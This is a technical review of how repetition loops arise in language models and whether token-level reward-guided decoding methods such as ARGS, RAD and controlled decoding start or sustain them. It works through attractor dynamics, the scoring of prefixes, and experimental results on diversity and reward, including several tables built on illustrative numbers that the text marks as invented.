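The newline token was the most common endpoint for the Pythia models, and the largest GPT-Neo model also ended up there from 59% of starting pairs. But under 4% of the GPT-Neo model's starting pairs led to a token that kept repeating. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine where the text tends to go, while something else about the trained network determines whether it stays there.

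Removing near-duplicate documents from the corpus made little difference: the figure was 46% for the standard Pythia-410M and 43% for the deduplicated version. This is a weak test, because the second model was trained for about one and a half passes over its smaller corpus and so saw much of the text twice. The endpoints also provided little evidence for the high-inflow explanation. The endpoint was a high-inflow token in 12 of 13 models, but it had more inflow than most equally common tokens in only one.

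The comparison can't refute the attention experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed how models learned and measured the result. Model families also differ in tokenizers, training schedules and other details, any of which might explain the contrast. The test is also very unlike ordinary writing. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window from two tokens to 16, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. The results are evidence against the idea that the corpus alone determines looping, but they don't show that a circuit causes it. They have little bearing on factual uncertainty or on the inference from repetitive text, which both need more context than two tokens.

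### The same loop can have different mechanisms

Loops may not all have the same explanation. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary texts, decoded greedily and kept the cases that ended in loops. They then presented each repeated phrase twice without the original opening, which prompted the model to copy it. The model wrote the same loop in both settings, so the researchers could compare what happened inside the model.

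After an ordinary opening, the model gave the looping phrase a high probability from the first pass, and most attention heads favored it to some degree. When the prompt was just two copies of the phrase, the probability started much lower and then rose sharply. Some heads favored a token that would have broken the loop.

Two attention heads contributed in both settings. After an ordinary opening, they became most active only once the text contained two complete cycles. This suggests that a loop can begin for one reason and then trigger a general copying mechanism that keeps it going. The evidence is correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution but didn't switch heads off to see whether the loops stopped.

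### Loops in reasoning models

Models that write long chains of reasoning have more opportunities to loop. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Numerical loops affected every type of model they tested, often during long calculations such as square roots. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. On problems chosen to provoke loops, they appeared in up to 45% of responses from open reasoning models, but in under 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models.

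In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping responses, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent shortly before a statement loop, and the model's attention to earlier uses of them increased. Duan and colleagues interpret this as an impasse in which the model can't find a solution and keeps restarting the same line of thought.

Attention then helps sustain the loop. The models concentrated their attention on the very beginning and the most recent part of the text, a pattern Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. Once copies of a sentence fill the recent part, they receive most of that attention, which makes another copy more likely.

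In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in other long texts, where some attention heads kept focusing on the repeated ending. When they deleted that ending from the model's stored context, most loops stopped. This intervention is better evidence that the recent copies sustain the loop.

### In what sense is a loop an attractor?

Researchers often call a loop an attractor, a term from dynamical systems for a state or cycle of states that nearby paths approach and then don't leave. The two-token test has attractors in this exact sense, since many starting pairs can lead to one token that then repeats forever.

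Ordinary greedy decoding is less straightforward, because the text keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier state. Instead, the model's internal activity settles down. Duan and colleagues compared the internal representations of the same word in successive copies of the repeated text and found that they became almost identical.

*LoopGuard* offers a partial explanation for models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of representing word order. In these models, attention depends on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. When the model repeats a passage in full, the tokens in the copy are as far apart as they were in the original, so the attention pattern and the prediction are nearly the same.

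When the decoder samples from the model's full distribution, a loop is an attractor only in a looser sense, because each pass leaves some chance of escape. If the chance of another copy levels off at 0.95, the loop continues for 19 more copies on average and then ends. It can last forever only if the chance of escape shrinks fast enough. In the invented table, if the chance of escape kept halving, more than 97% of the texts still looping after the sixth pass would never escape.

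Truncated sampling can make a loop impossible to escape. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, once every token in the repeated phrase has a probability of at least 0.9, the sampler can only choose the next token of the phrase, as greedy decoding would.

Loops also occur in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes repetition in one such model as movement towards an attracting fixed point. The cause was self-conditioning, in which each step uses the previous step's estimate of the finished text. A model trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition. As in models that write one token at a time, the loop depends on the model receiving its own earlier output as input.

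### How often models loop without steering

Looping rates depend heavily on the model, the task and the decoding method. The studies in this table also define a loop in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model and task | Decoding | Outputs with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repetitions are not all alike* | Pythia-1.4B continuing ordinary text | Greedy | 82% |
| Pipis and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-1.5B on competition mathematics | Greedy | 76% |
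| Pipis and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-32B on competition mathematics | Greedy | 37% |
| Duan and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-7B on problems chosen to provoke loops | "Balanced" setting | 62% |
| Duan and colleagues | Distilled Qwen-7B on competition mathematics | "Balanced" setting | 7% |

The last two rows use the same model and decoding settings, so they show how much the task matters. The difficulty of the problem matters too. Pipis and colleagues found that another small reasoning model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest competition problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest.

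Larger models looped less in experiments by Pipis and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and looping. Training may be part of the reason some models loop more than others. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for its teacher. If it had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped no more often than its teacher.

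*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) gives a broader estimate, based on 256,000 texts generated by 16 open models from four families. The models continued short openings with no particular topic, such as "Let's break this down", without the chat template, the formatting that normally marks a user's message and the model's reply. Sampling used temperature 1 and p = 0.9. A text counted as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

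By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek models and 10.3% for the Qwen models. These figures don't describe normal chatbot use, because with a chat template the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

Over 96% of the degenerate passages continued to the 4,096-token limit, even though the decoder was sampling at temperature 1. Truncation may be one reason, since truncating at p = 0.9 can remove every token that would end a well-established loop. Kwon and Zou didn't test this by sampling without truncation.

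The loops also started late, on average after about 3,000 characters in the DeepSeek models and 6,900 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The steering experiments by Khanov and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens, or roughly 600 characters of English, so they could not have detected loops that begin this late, with or without a reward.

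## How can token-by-token reward steering start a loop or keep it going?

A base model deep in a loop gives the next looping token a probability close to one. Just before the loop started, that token may have been only one of several plausible choices. A reward can therefore be strong enough to start a loop but too weak to break it once it is established.

### The condition for repeating

Suppose the text has just reached the end of a sentence. Token a would begin repeating that sentence, and token b, the best alternative, would begin a new one. Greedy steering takes the token with the highest log-probability plus weighted reward, so it picks a when

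log p(a) + w × r(a) > log p(b) + w × r(b)

Here r(a) is the reward model's score for the prefix with a added, and r(b) is the same for b. Rearranging gives

log[ p(a) / p(b) ] > w × [ r(b) − r(a) ]

The left side measures how strongly the base model favors the repeat, and the right side measures how strongly the reward favors the exit. The table applies this condition at w = 1.5, using invented probabilities that change in the direction self-reinforcement predicts.

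| Copies of the sentence so far | p(a), repeat | p(b), exit | Choice if rewards are equal | Reward lead needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Exit | 0.46 for a |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Repeat | 0.27 for b |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.12 | Repeat | 1.18 for b |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Repeat | 2.57 for b |

In the first row, the repeat is half as probable as the exit, so it outscores the exit only if its reward is more than 0.46 higher. In the last row, log(0.95/0.02) is 3.86, so the exit outscores the repeat only if its reward is more than 3.86/1.5, or 2.57, higher. One misleading reward score can therefore start a loop that the base model's probabilities sustain, even when the repeat no longer has the higher reward.

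Whether the decoder leaves the loop also depends on when the reward model starts to score the exit higher. A lead of 1 is enough if it appears as soon as the sentence has occurred twice, but too small if it appears only after the third copy.

Even random errors in the reward could start a loop far more often than they end one. If the difference between the two rewards were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be large enough to start the loop about 18% of the time, and large enough to end the established loop less than once in a million tries. But random errors also make the decoder choose less probable tokens in ordinary text, which may stop some loops from forming. We can't tell from the inequality which effect is larger.

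A higher reward weight can make loops more or less likely. Doubling w to 3 halves every lead in the table, so a mistaken reward can more easily start a loop and a sound one can more easily break it.

Greedy steering stays in a loop only if the inequality holds at every position in the repeated phrase. A large enough reward for a different token at any one of those positions therefore breaks the loop, at least temporarily.

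An experiment without reward steering suggests how much a few tokens matter at the start of a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies pruned language models (models with some of their weights removed), describes replacing two tokens at the onset of a loop with other high-probability candidates. This reduced repetition, measured as the share of a text covered by a single phrase, from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. Because the replacements led away from loops, the result is only indirect evidence that a reward could lead into them.

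If the decoder samples, a reward lead shifts the odds between the two tokens, as exact steering does for complete responses. When the repeating token has a probability of 0.95, the exit has 0.02, and their rewards are equal, the odds of repeating are 47.5 to 1. A reward lead of 1 for the exit lowers them to about 10.6 to 1. If these were the only candidates, the decoder would then choose the exit about 9% of the time, whereas greedy steering would still repeat every time.

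### Why prefix scores can take any value

The rewards in the inequality are scores for unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give a prefix any score.

The proof starts by splitting the score of a response into increments, one for each token. The score of a prefix is the sum of the increments so far, and the score of the complete response is the sum of all of them. Training constrains only the score of the complete response. If training leads to a score of 3 for a three-token response, many different sets of increments could add up to that total.

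| Increments | Score after one token | After two | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5, −4, 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

All three rows produce the same loss, because the loss contains only the final column. More generally, there are more unknown increments than complete scores to determine them, so the equations have no unique solution. (The argument needs prefixes to be distinct from complete responses. An end-of-text marker ensures this.)

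The second row shows a limiting case that Rashid and colleagues describe, in which every prefix scores zero and the whole reward arrives with the last token. All candidates then have equal rewards until the last token, so steering has no effect before it. In a 128-token response, the base model alone would determine the first 127 tokens. Any loop in those tokens would come from the base model, and changing w would neither cause nor stop it.

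Scores like those in the third row would steer decoding strongly but misleadingly. The first token gets a very high score and the second a very low one, although neither score is informative about the finished response.

### How informative are prefix scores in practice?

The theorem describes what the training loss allows. In a real reward model, prefix scores can't vary independently, because the model applies the same weights to every text. Features that make a complete response score well may also raise the score of its opening.

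Rashid and colleagues tested this on a small scale with 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut the summaries in 10 pairs to a quarter of their length, 10 to half and 10 to three quarters, and left the other 10 pairs whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, a reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with these choices for 80% of the complete pairs, but for only 50% of those cut to a quarter, 43% of those cut to half and 50% of those cut to three quarters.

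Agreement of 50% is no better than chance. But with about ten pairs at each length, the figures are very rough, and the judges had to guess how each fragment would continue.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence. On 50 prompts from the dataset of helpful and harmless answers, a reward model's scores for partial responses correlated with its scores for the finished ones, and the correlation rose steadily as the text grew. Some of that rise is automatic, since the partial response makes up a growing share of the final one. A correlation calculated across prompts would also be higher if some prompts attract higher scores throughout. Choosing between candidates in token-level decoding is harder, because they share a prompt and differ only in their last token.

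Short prefixes are especially difficult. According to *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025), they carry less information, and better and worse prefixes usually have closer scores. At a fixed reward weight, small score differences change few token choices, so steering may do little near the start of a response.

Prefix scores can also depend on where the text stops. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on steering models that describe images, explains that a reward model's score depends partly on how well formed the text is. A better response that breaks off mid-word may therefore score lower than a worse one.

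This error could favor repetition when one candidate token completes a familiar phrase and another only begins an unusual word. The first leaves text that reads as complete, while the second leaves a fragment that doesn't make sense until the next token arrives. A decoder that scores every token makes this comparison constantly, but scoring only after each sentence mostly avoids it.

### The exact value of a prefix

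The exact steered distribution doesn't have this problem, because it judges a prefix by the finished responses that could follow. Its probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for every response that begins that way. This sum equals p(prefix), times the average of exp(w × final reward) over the base model's completions, divided by the constant Z. The exact value function is the logarithm of that average, divided by w:

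V(prefix) = (1/w) × log E[ exp( w × final reward ) ]

E stands for the average over the base model's completions. Dividing the steered probability of the prefix plus one token by that of the prefix alone gives the exact rule for choosing a token:

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × exp( w × [ V(prefix plus token) − V(prefix) ] )

V(prefix) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The rule therefore has the same form as the sampling rule in *ARGS*, but with V in place of the immediate score. For a finished response, V is the reward.

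*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this quantity a soft value. When w is close to zero, V is close to the average final reward. As w grows without limit, V approaches the highest reward any completion can reach.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) includes an identity that can be used to check token scores. When you add up log(q/p) over all the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving w × reward − log Z. The total adjustment to the response therefore depends on its final reward, however the reward rises and falls along the way. An arbitrary scorer may not satisfy this identity.

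V is difficult to obtain. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method based on the same token-level rule and notes that it needs a soft value at every prefix. *Collab* (2025) describes *ARGS* and controlled decoding as ways to approximate a token's optimal value.

### Pleasing phrases, progress and endings

An immediate score is myopic, meaning it ignores what comes next. Suppose a reply begins "I'm happy to help with that." One candidate for the next token begins another polite sentence, another begins the first instruction, and the base model gives both the same probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

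| | Another polite sentence | First instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Final reward of every completion | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of selection with the immediate score, w = 1.5 | 68% | 32% |
| Chance of selection with the exact value, w = 1.5 | 5% | 95% |

The polite opening already sounds pleasant, but one word of an instruction isn't useful yet. Greedy steering on the immediate score would therefore select the polite opening every time. The same choice could arise after the next sentence, and each polite sentence would make a similar one more probable under the base model.

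The reward for progress also comes too late to help. The score may rise sharply once the instruction is complete, but by then every candidate comes after that instruction and shares the increase. The decoder compares only the candidates at the current step, so a shared increase doesn't affect its choice.

Steering can wrongly reject an ending in the same way. Suppose a finished answer would score 2.0 if it stopped, while adding the first word of a courteous remark would raise the immediate score to 2.2. If the remark would lead to rambling text with a final reward of 1, the exact value favors stopping by 1.0, but the immediate score favors continuing by 0.2. Each continuation gives the base model another chance to repeat itself. Steering could also make the opposite error and end the answer too soon.

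Whether a real reward model makes these mistakes depends on what it has learned. It receives the whole prefix, so it may give a second polite sentence a low score immediately. Khanov and colleagues found that average reward fell when the reward weight w was too large. They suggested this might be because a high weight favors short-term rewards, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

### Candidate limits and fixed lengths

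The inequality assumes that the exit token is available, but in practice the decoder considers only the base model's k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 10, the looping token has a probability of 0.95, and the end-of-text marker is the eleventh most probable token. No reward, however large, can then end the text at that step. One of the nine other candidates may break the loop, but they may also all lead to variants of the same phrase.

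Raising k gives the decoder more tokens that could end a loop, but it also makes a large reward-model error more likely among the candidates. A greedy decoder tends to select the candidate with the most overestimated reward. If errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest of 10 errors averages 0.77, and the largest of 40 averages 1.08. However, the extra candidates have lower base probabilities, so they need larger errors to be selected. Khanov and colleagues saw only slight differences between k = 10 and k = 40 in their experiments.

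The limit exists partly to save computation, but it also keeps the decoder close to the base model. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that a decoder that maximises only reward can drift towards unnatural text that has low probability under the base model.

A candidate limit blocks improbable tokens one at a time, which gives some protection against that drift but none against an established loop, because the base model gives the looping token the highest probability.

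A fixed output length can also lead to repetition. The published pseudocode for *ARGS* adds tokens until it reaches a set number, as does the decoding procedure by Rashid and colleagues, whereas Deng and Raffel's procedure stops at the end-of-text marker. If an implementation ignored that marker, the model would have to keep writing after completing its answer. When models had to list 25 items but far fewer existed, they often repeated earlier ones to fill the list.

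It isn't clear that this happened in the *ARGS* experiments. Khanov and colleagues describe 128 tokens as a maximum, and one of their sample responses from ordinary greedy decoding is a single short question. But anyone measuring loops needs to check whether repetition begins before or after the first end-of-text marker, because repetition after it reflects the stopping rule more than the reward.

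### What each method uses as its token score

The best-known methods replace the exact value with different quantities, so they are prone to different errors. Each method multiplies its score by a weight and adds the result to the base model's log-probability or logit. In the table, RAD stands for Reward-Augmented Decoding, Deng and Raffel's method.

| Method | Score for a candidate token | What training fits |
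|---|---|---|
| *ARGS* | Reward model's score for the prefix plus the token | Preferences between complete responses |
| RAD | Predicted label, from 0 to 1, for the prefix plus the token | The complete text's label, at every prefix |
| Controlled decoding | Predicted average final reward | Final rewards of the base model's responses |
| GenARM | Log-probability of the token under a second model | Preferences between complete responses, using the sum of token scores |

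Theorem 1 applies directly to *ARGS*, whose training never includes a score for a prefix, but not to RAD. Deng and Raffel train their model to predict the complete text's label from each prefix, using a squared error that is weighted more heavily later in the text. In a 20-token text, the last prefix has 20 times the weight of the first. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average, so the score approximates the average label of training texts that begin with that prefix. The score is therefore a forecast, but it reflects how the training texts continue rather than how the base model would.

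RAD's scores also lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted rewards of two tokens can differ by at most w. After six copies in the first table, making the exit token more probable than the looping token requires a difference of more than 3.86. RAD could not produce that difference at w = 1.5, but it could with a large enough weight.

Controlled decoding comes closer to the exact value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a prefix scorer to predict the average final reward when the base model completes the response. The exact value instead uses an average of exponentiated rewards, which gives more weight to the best completions, and it accounts for the decoder's continued steering after the current token.

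*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026), a thesis that incorporates *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), gives an example where this difference matters. One prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Which prefix has the higher value depends on how value is defined.

| Definition of value | Prefix leading to 6 or −6 | Prefix leading to 4 |
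|---|---|---|
| Average final reward | 0 | 4 |
| Exact value, w = 0.1 | 1.70 | 4 |
| Exact value, w = 1.5 | 5.54 | 4 |
| Highest reachable reward | 6 | 4 |

Controlled decoding gives the second prefix a higher score, although only the first can lead to the best response. Rashid concludes that a prefix's value should be the highest reward it can reach, regardless of what the base model is likely to write. Neither this value nor controlled decoding's score is the exact value under a KL penalty. If a prefix had a one-in-a-million chance of earning the reward of 6 and otherwise earned −6, its highest reachable reward would still be 6, but its exact value at w = 1.5 would be −3.2. Steering towards the highest reachable reward makes sense only if the decoder can find the rare good completion.

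Scoring a prefix by the average reward of its completions should help a decoder avoid loops, because prefixes that often lead to badly scored loops get low values. However, a scorer can learn this only if its training responses contain such loops, and sampled responses may rarely contain them. In the GPT-2 experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, text produced by pure sampling almost never ended in repetition, while most greedy passages did. A scorer trained on sampled completions could therefore give a high value to a prefix from which a greedy decoder would loop. Computing the average exactly would not fix this, because the average is still over sampled completions.

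*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model as its reward model. It defines the reward of a response as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this second model, which is trained so that preferred responses have higher sums. At each step, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the second model's probability raised to the power w.

Xu and colleagues prove that sums of this kind can represent any reward for complete responses, up to a constant for each prompt. Even so, responses sampled token by token generally don't follow the exact steered distribution, because the decoder rescales the probabilities after every token by a factor that depends on the prefix.

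GenARM could also reinforce a loop in a way the other methods don't. Its second model is a language model, and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which presents a related method, trains the reward model by adapting pretrained weights. If such a model keeps language models' usual tendency to copy, its score for a looping token will rise with each repeat.

Suppose the second model gives the looping token a probability of 0.9 and the token that exits the loop 0.05. The odds of repeating are 47.5 to 1 under the base model, and steering with w = 1.5 raises them to about 3,600 to 1. These numbers are invented, and preference training might instead teach the second model to give loops a low probability.

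### Tests for the cause of a loop

A few changes to the decoding procedure can help separate the possible causes. They follow from the selection rule and require no new training.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Set w to zero | Loops remain as common | The base model loops by itself |
| Rescore the finished text | The loop scores higher than the same answer without repetition | The reward model scores degenerate text too high |
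| Rescore the finished text | The loop scores lower | Prefix scoring or the base model is responsible |
| Replace greedy choice with sampling | Loops disappear | The search for a maximum is responsible |

A test that sets w to zero should keep everything else the same, including the prompts, candidate limit and maximum length. Another useful test is to switch the reward off once the text contains two or three copies of a phrase. If the loop continues, the base model can sustain it, even if the reward started it.

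Loops that appear only with steering need a further check, because almost any disturbance to decoding can change which prompts lead to loops. One control is to shuffle the rewards among the candidates at each step, which keeps the sizes of the rewards but removes their information about each candidate. If shuffled rewards produce just as many loops, the disturbance is a better explanation than the reward model's preferences.

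For the rescoring test, a fair comparison is the same response cut off just before the first repeat, if that shorter version is a complete answer. Both versions need a proper ending, because a response that hit the length limit is still a prefix.

If the loop scores lower, the scores at the point where it began help separate the remaining causes. Prefix scoring contributed if the looping token had a higher reward there than the token that would have avoided the loop, and was chosen only because of that reward. If the looping token would have been chosen anyway, the base model was already heading into the loop.

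The sampling test should use the same scores and weight at a temperature of 1. Khanov and colleagues used 0.7 for their sampling variant, dividing the whole score by that number. This effectively raises w from 1.5 to about 2.14 and also makes the base model's likely tokens more likely, so it changes more than the selection method. If loops persist at a temperature of 1, the candidate limit is worth checking next, because sampling can't select a token that would end the loop if the limit has removed it.

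## Does reward steering make text more repetitive in experiments?

Reward steering at moderate weights mostly does not make text more repetitive. In the best-known experiment, greedy decoding with a reward gave slightly more varied text than greedy decoding without one. Heavier steering damages text, but the measurements show incoherence and lower judged quality more clearly than loops.

### Moderate steering reduced repetition

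Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, on the preferred answers in the dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained the reward model on the same dataset, then generated answers of up to 128 tokens to the dataset's test prompts. They set w to 1.5 because that gave the highest average reward on a separate set of prompts.

In the table, coherence is the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the answer, which are numerical summaries of their meaning.

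| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Greedy with steering | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| Sampling with steering | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

Khanov and colleagues found that steering raised the average reward of greedy decoding by 19.56%. This is weak evidence of quality, because the same reward model steered the text and scored it. The gain in diversity is more informative, because the method does not directly optimize for it.

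Sampling had a larger effect on diversity than the reward did. Steering raised the diversity score under greedy decoding by 0.051, while switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised it by 0.164 without a reward and by 0.102 with one.

The reward had no consistent effect on diversity under sampling. Diversity fell slightly in the table, from 0.783 to 0.772, but the steered decoder chose from 10 candidates and the unsteered one from 40. A shorter list reduces variety by itself. With the original LLaMA-7B, before fine-tuning, diversity rose from 0.679 to 0.700 under sampling and from 0.567 to 0.611 under greedy decoding.

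A reward can prevent a loop, as in one pair of answers to a user who asked how to put on a Christmas light show. In the unsteered greedy answer, a question about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect appeared three times. With steering, the answer suggested lights, power strips, timers and a test run.

Khanov and colleagues also varied the reward weight. Average reward rose up to a point and then fell, which is over-steering. Diversity generally stayed above the greedy baseline. Coherence held up at weights of 0.5 and 1 but declined when the weight became too large. That decline isn't evidence of loops, because the coherence score mainly measures whether an answer stays on topic, and repetitive text can still be on topic.

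GPT-4 then compared answers to 300 prompts. The steered answer won or tied in 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding, but in only 54.33% of those with top-k sampling. If 10% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 55% of the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that steering improves on greedy decoding, but weak evidence that it improves on top-k sampling.

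### Some steered answers still repeated themselves

Some steered answers were repetitive, though the averages don't show it. When a user asked about winter gloves, greedy steering at w = 1.5 recommended leather ones, then began seven sentences in a row with "They are also" and called the gloves durable three times. Another steered answer, about teaching a child addition, began five sentences with "I think the best way to". The unsteered greedy decoder didn't repeat itself in either case.

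Neither steered answer is a verbatim loop. When diversity is calculated from words instead of tokens, the steered glove answer scores about 0.54, compared with about 0.33 for the unsteered Christmas answer. The unsteered reply to the glove question, which only asks what the user means by "winter glove", scores a perfect 1 because it is too short to repeat any pair of words. Two methods that produce answers of different lengths can therefore have different average diversity scores even if they loop equally often.

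The glove answer fits the earlier account of pleasing phrases, but the text alone can't confirm that explanation.

The length limit also prevents a firm conclusion. The glove answer is 95 words long, close to the 128-token limit, so it may have been about to end or to settle into an exact loop.

### Steering compared with preference training

Khanov and colleagues also compared steering with two methods that change a model's weights. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested all three methods on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with questions and answers from Reddit.

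| Method | Average reward | Diversity score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, w = 2 | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

All three produced repetitive text. A text would score 0.322 if about 31% of its n-grams at each length were repeats, and 0.096 if about 54% were.

Steering produced the least repetitive text of the three methods at a similar reward. But the comparison doesn't include a diversity score for OPT-1.3B before steering or preference training, so we can't tell whether any of the methods made repetition worse. DPO's result also suggests that a separate reward model doesn't cause every repetitive output, since DPO doesn't use one.

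### Reward can rise while quality falls

A newer experiment by Wang and colleagues found a kind of damage that is harder to notice. They applied the same steering rule to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with greedy selection and weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts from the dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and used GPT-4 to compare 300 of them with unsteered answers.

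At a weight of 0.5, they saw no reward exploitation. At higher weights, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 preferred the unsteered answer more than 60% of the time. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is about three percentage points, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

This differs from the over-steering that Khanov and colleagues saw at high weights. There, the measured reward eventually fell, which would alert anyone monitoring it. In the Qwen3 experiment, the reward suggested that the answers were improving. Choosing the weight with the highest average reward could then mean choosing one that makes answers worse. (Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by capping the reward.)

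The steered answers scored higher than the unsteered ones even at the end, which suggests that the reward model scored the final text too highly and that its errors weren't limited to prefixes. This is less certain if a length limit cut the answers off.

Different reward models also rank the same answers differently. Wang and colleagues sampled ten Qwen3 responses per prompt and ranked them with two reward models, one of which they had used for steering. The two models put 40.3% of response pairs in opposite orders. They ranked the same response first for only 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. An answer can therefore gain a lot of reward under one model without being better by another standard.

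These results don't show that the worse answers looped. The weight sweep includes only the average reward and GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4's instructions covered helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, so a repetitive answer would probably lose points, but so would a vague or inaccurate one.

A weight of 1.5 helped LLaMA-7B while similar weights harmed Qwen3, but the weights aren't directly comparable, because one reward model may spread its scores more widely than another. Qwen3's unsteered answers were probably also better than LLaMA-7B's. LLaMA-7B often responded with an unnecessary question, so it had plenty of room to improve.

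### Moderate steering had little effect on newer models

Wang and colleagues used the weights that performed best before reward exploitation or over-steering began for their main comparison. These were 0.5 when the reward model scored prefixes directly, as in *ARGS*, and 1.5 for controlled decoding. All the decoders were greedy. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without steering, then with it.

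| Model and prompts | Steering method | Diversity score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, helpful and harmless | Prefix scoring | 0.80 → 0.78 | 2.76 → 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, helpful and harmless | Controlled decoding | 0.80 → 0.79 | 2.76 → 3.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | Prefix scoring | 0.79 → 0.82 | 2.95 → 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | Controlled decoding | 0.79 → 0.77 | 2.95 → 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, helpful and harmless | Prefix scoring | 0.81 → 0.80 | −0.24 → 1.87 |
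| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Reddit | Prefix scoring | 0.82 → 0.85 | 1.62 → 2.97 |

The changes in diversity are small and go in both directions. Under greedy decoding, the unsteered models scored about 0.8, compared with 0.619 for the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. The newer models may have looped less in short answers, which would have left fewer loops for a reward to break.

Still, averages don't show how many answers loop. The decline in the first row, from 0.80 to 0.78, could come from total loops in 2.5% of answers or from many small changes in wording.

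The largest decline in diversity came from a variant of controlled decoding that rescaled the rewards. On the Reddit prompts, Wang and colleagues stretched the reward gap between the best and worst of ten sampled responses to 15 points before training the value function. Diversity fell from 0.79 without steering to 0.69. The extra repetition brought no gain in reward, which averaged 3.09, compared with 3.10 for ordinary controlled decoding.

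At a weight of 1.5, a 15-point gap adds 22.5 to the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, enough to override almost any ranking by the base model. Gaps between individual tokens would usually be smaller, because a value function predicts average reward. On the other set of prompts, where the rescaled gap was 10 points, diversity stayed at 0.79. The decline may therefore reflect excessive steering, but a single result can't establish that.

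### Controlled decoding failed on Llama 3

Controlled decoding had no advantage over scoring prefixes directly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though its value function predicts the reward of the finished answer. Wang and colleagues trained the value function on ten sampled responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The average reward dropped quickly as they increased the reward weight, with noticeable losses even at small weights.

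A second reward model gave more stable results, but the best improvement was only 0.06. Doubling the training data didn't help, nor did changing the learning rate or the design of the value function.

The measured reward fell, so this wasn't reward exploitation. It doesn't look like ordinary over-steering either, because even light steering was harmful. Direct prefix scoring worked on the same model, so the value function is the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues suggest it may not have generalized from the training prompts to the test prompts.

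Wang and colleagues don't give diversity scores for the failed runs, so the lower reward could reflect repetition or some other fault.

### Strong steering towards an attribute

Some of the clearest examples of damaged text come from methods that steer towards a simple attribute, such as positive sentiment. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a failure they call attribute collapse, in which fluency drops quickly once the steering weight passes a critical value, even though the text still has the desired attribute.

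They studied 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Medium. At each step, the decoder multiplied a token's probability by the probability that the text had the desired attribute, with this second probability raised to the power of the weight. Taking logarithms gives the usual sum of log-probability and weighted reward, where the reward is the logarithm of the attribute probability. But the reward came from a classifier that compared two versions of GPT-2, one adapted to each sentiment, rather than from human preferences between answers.

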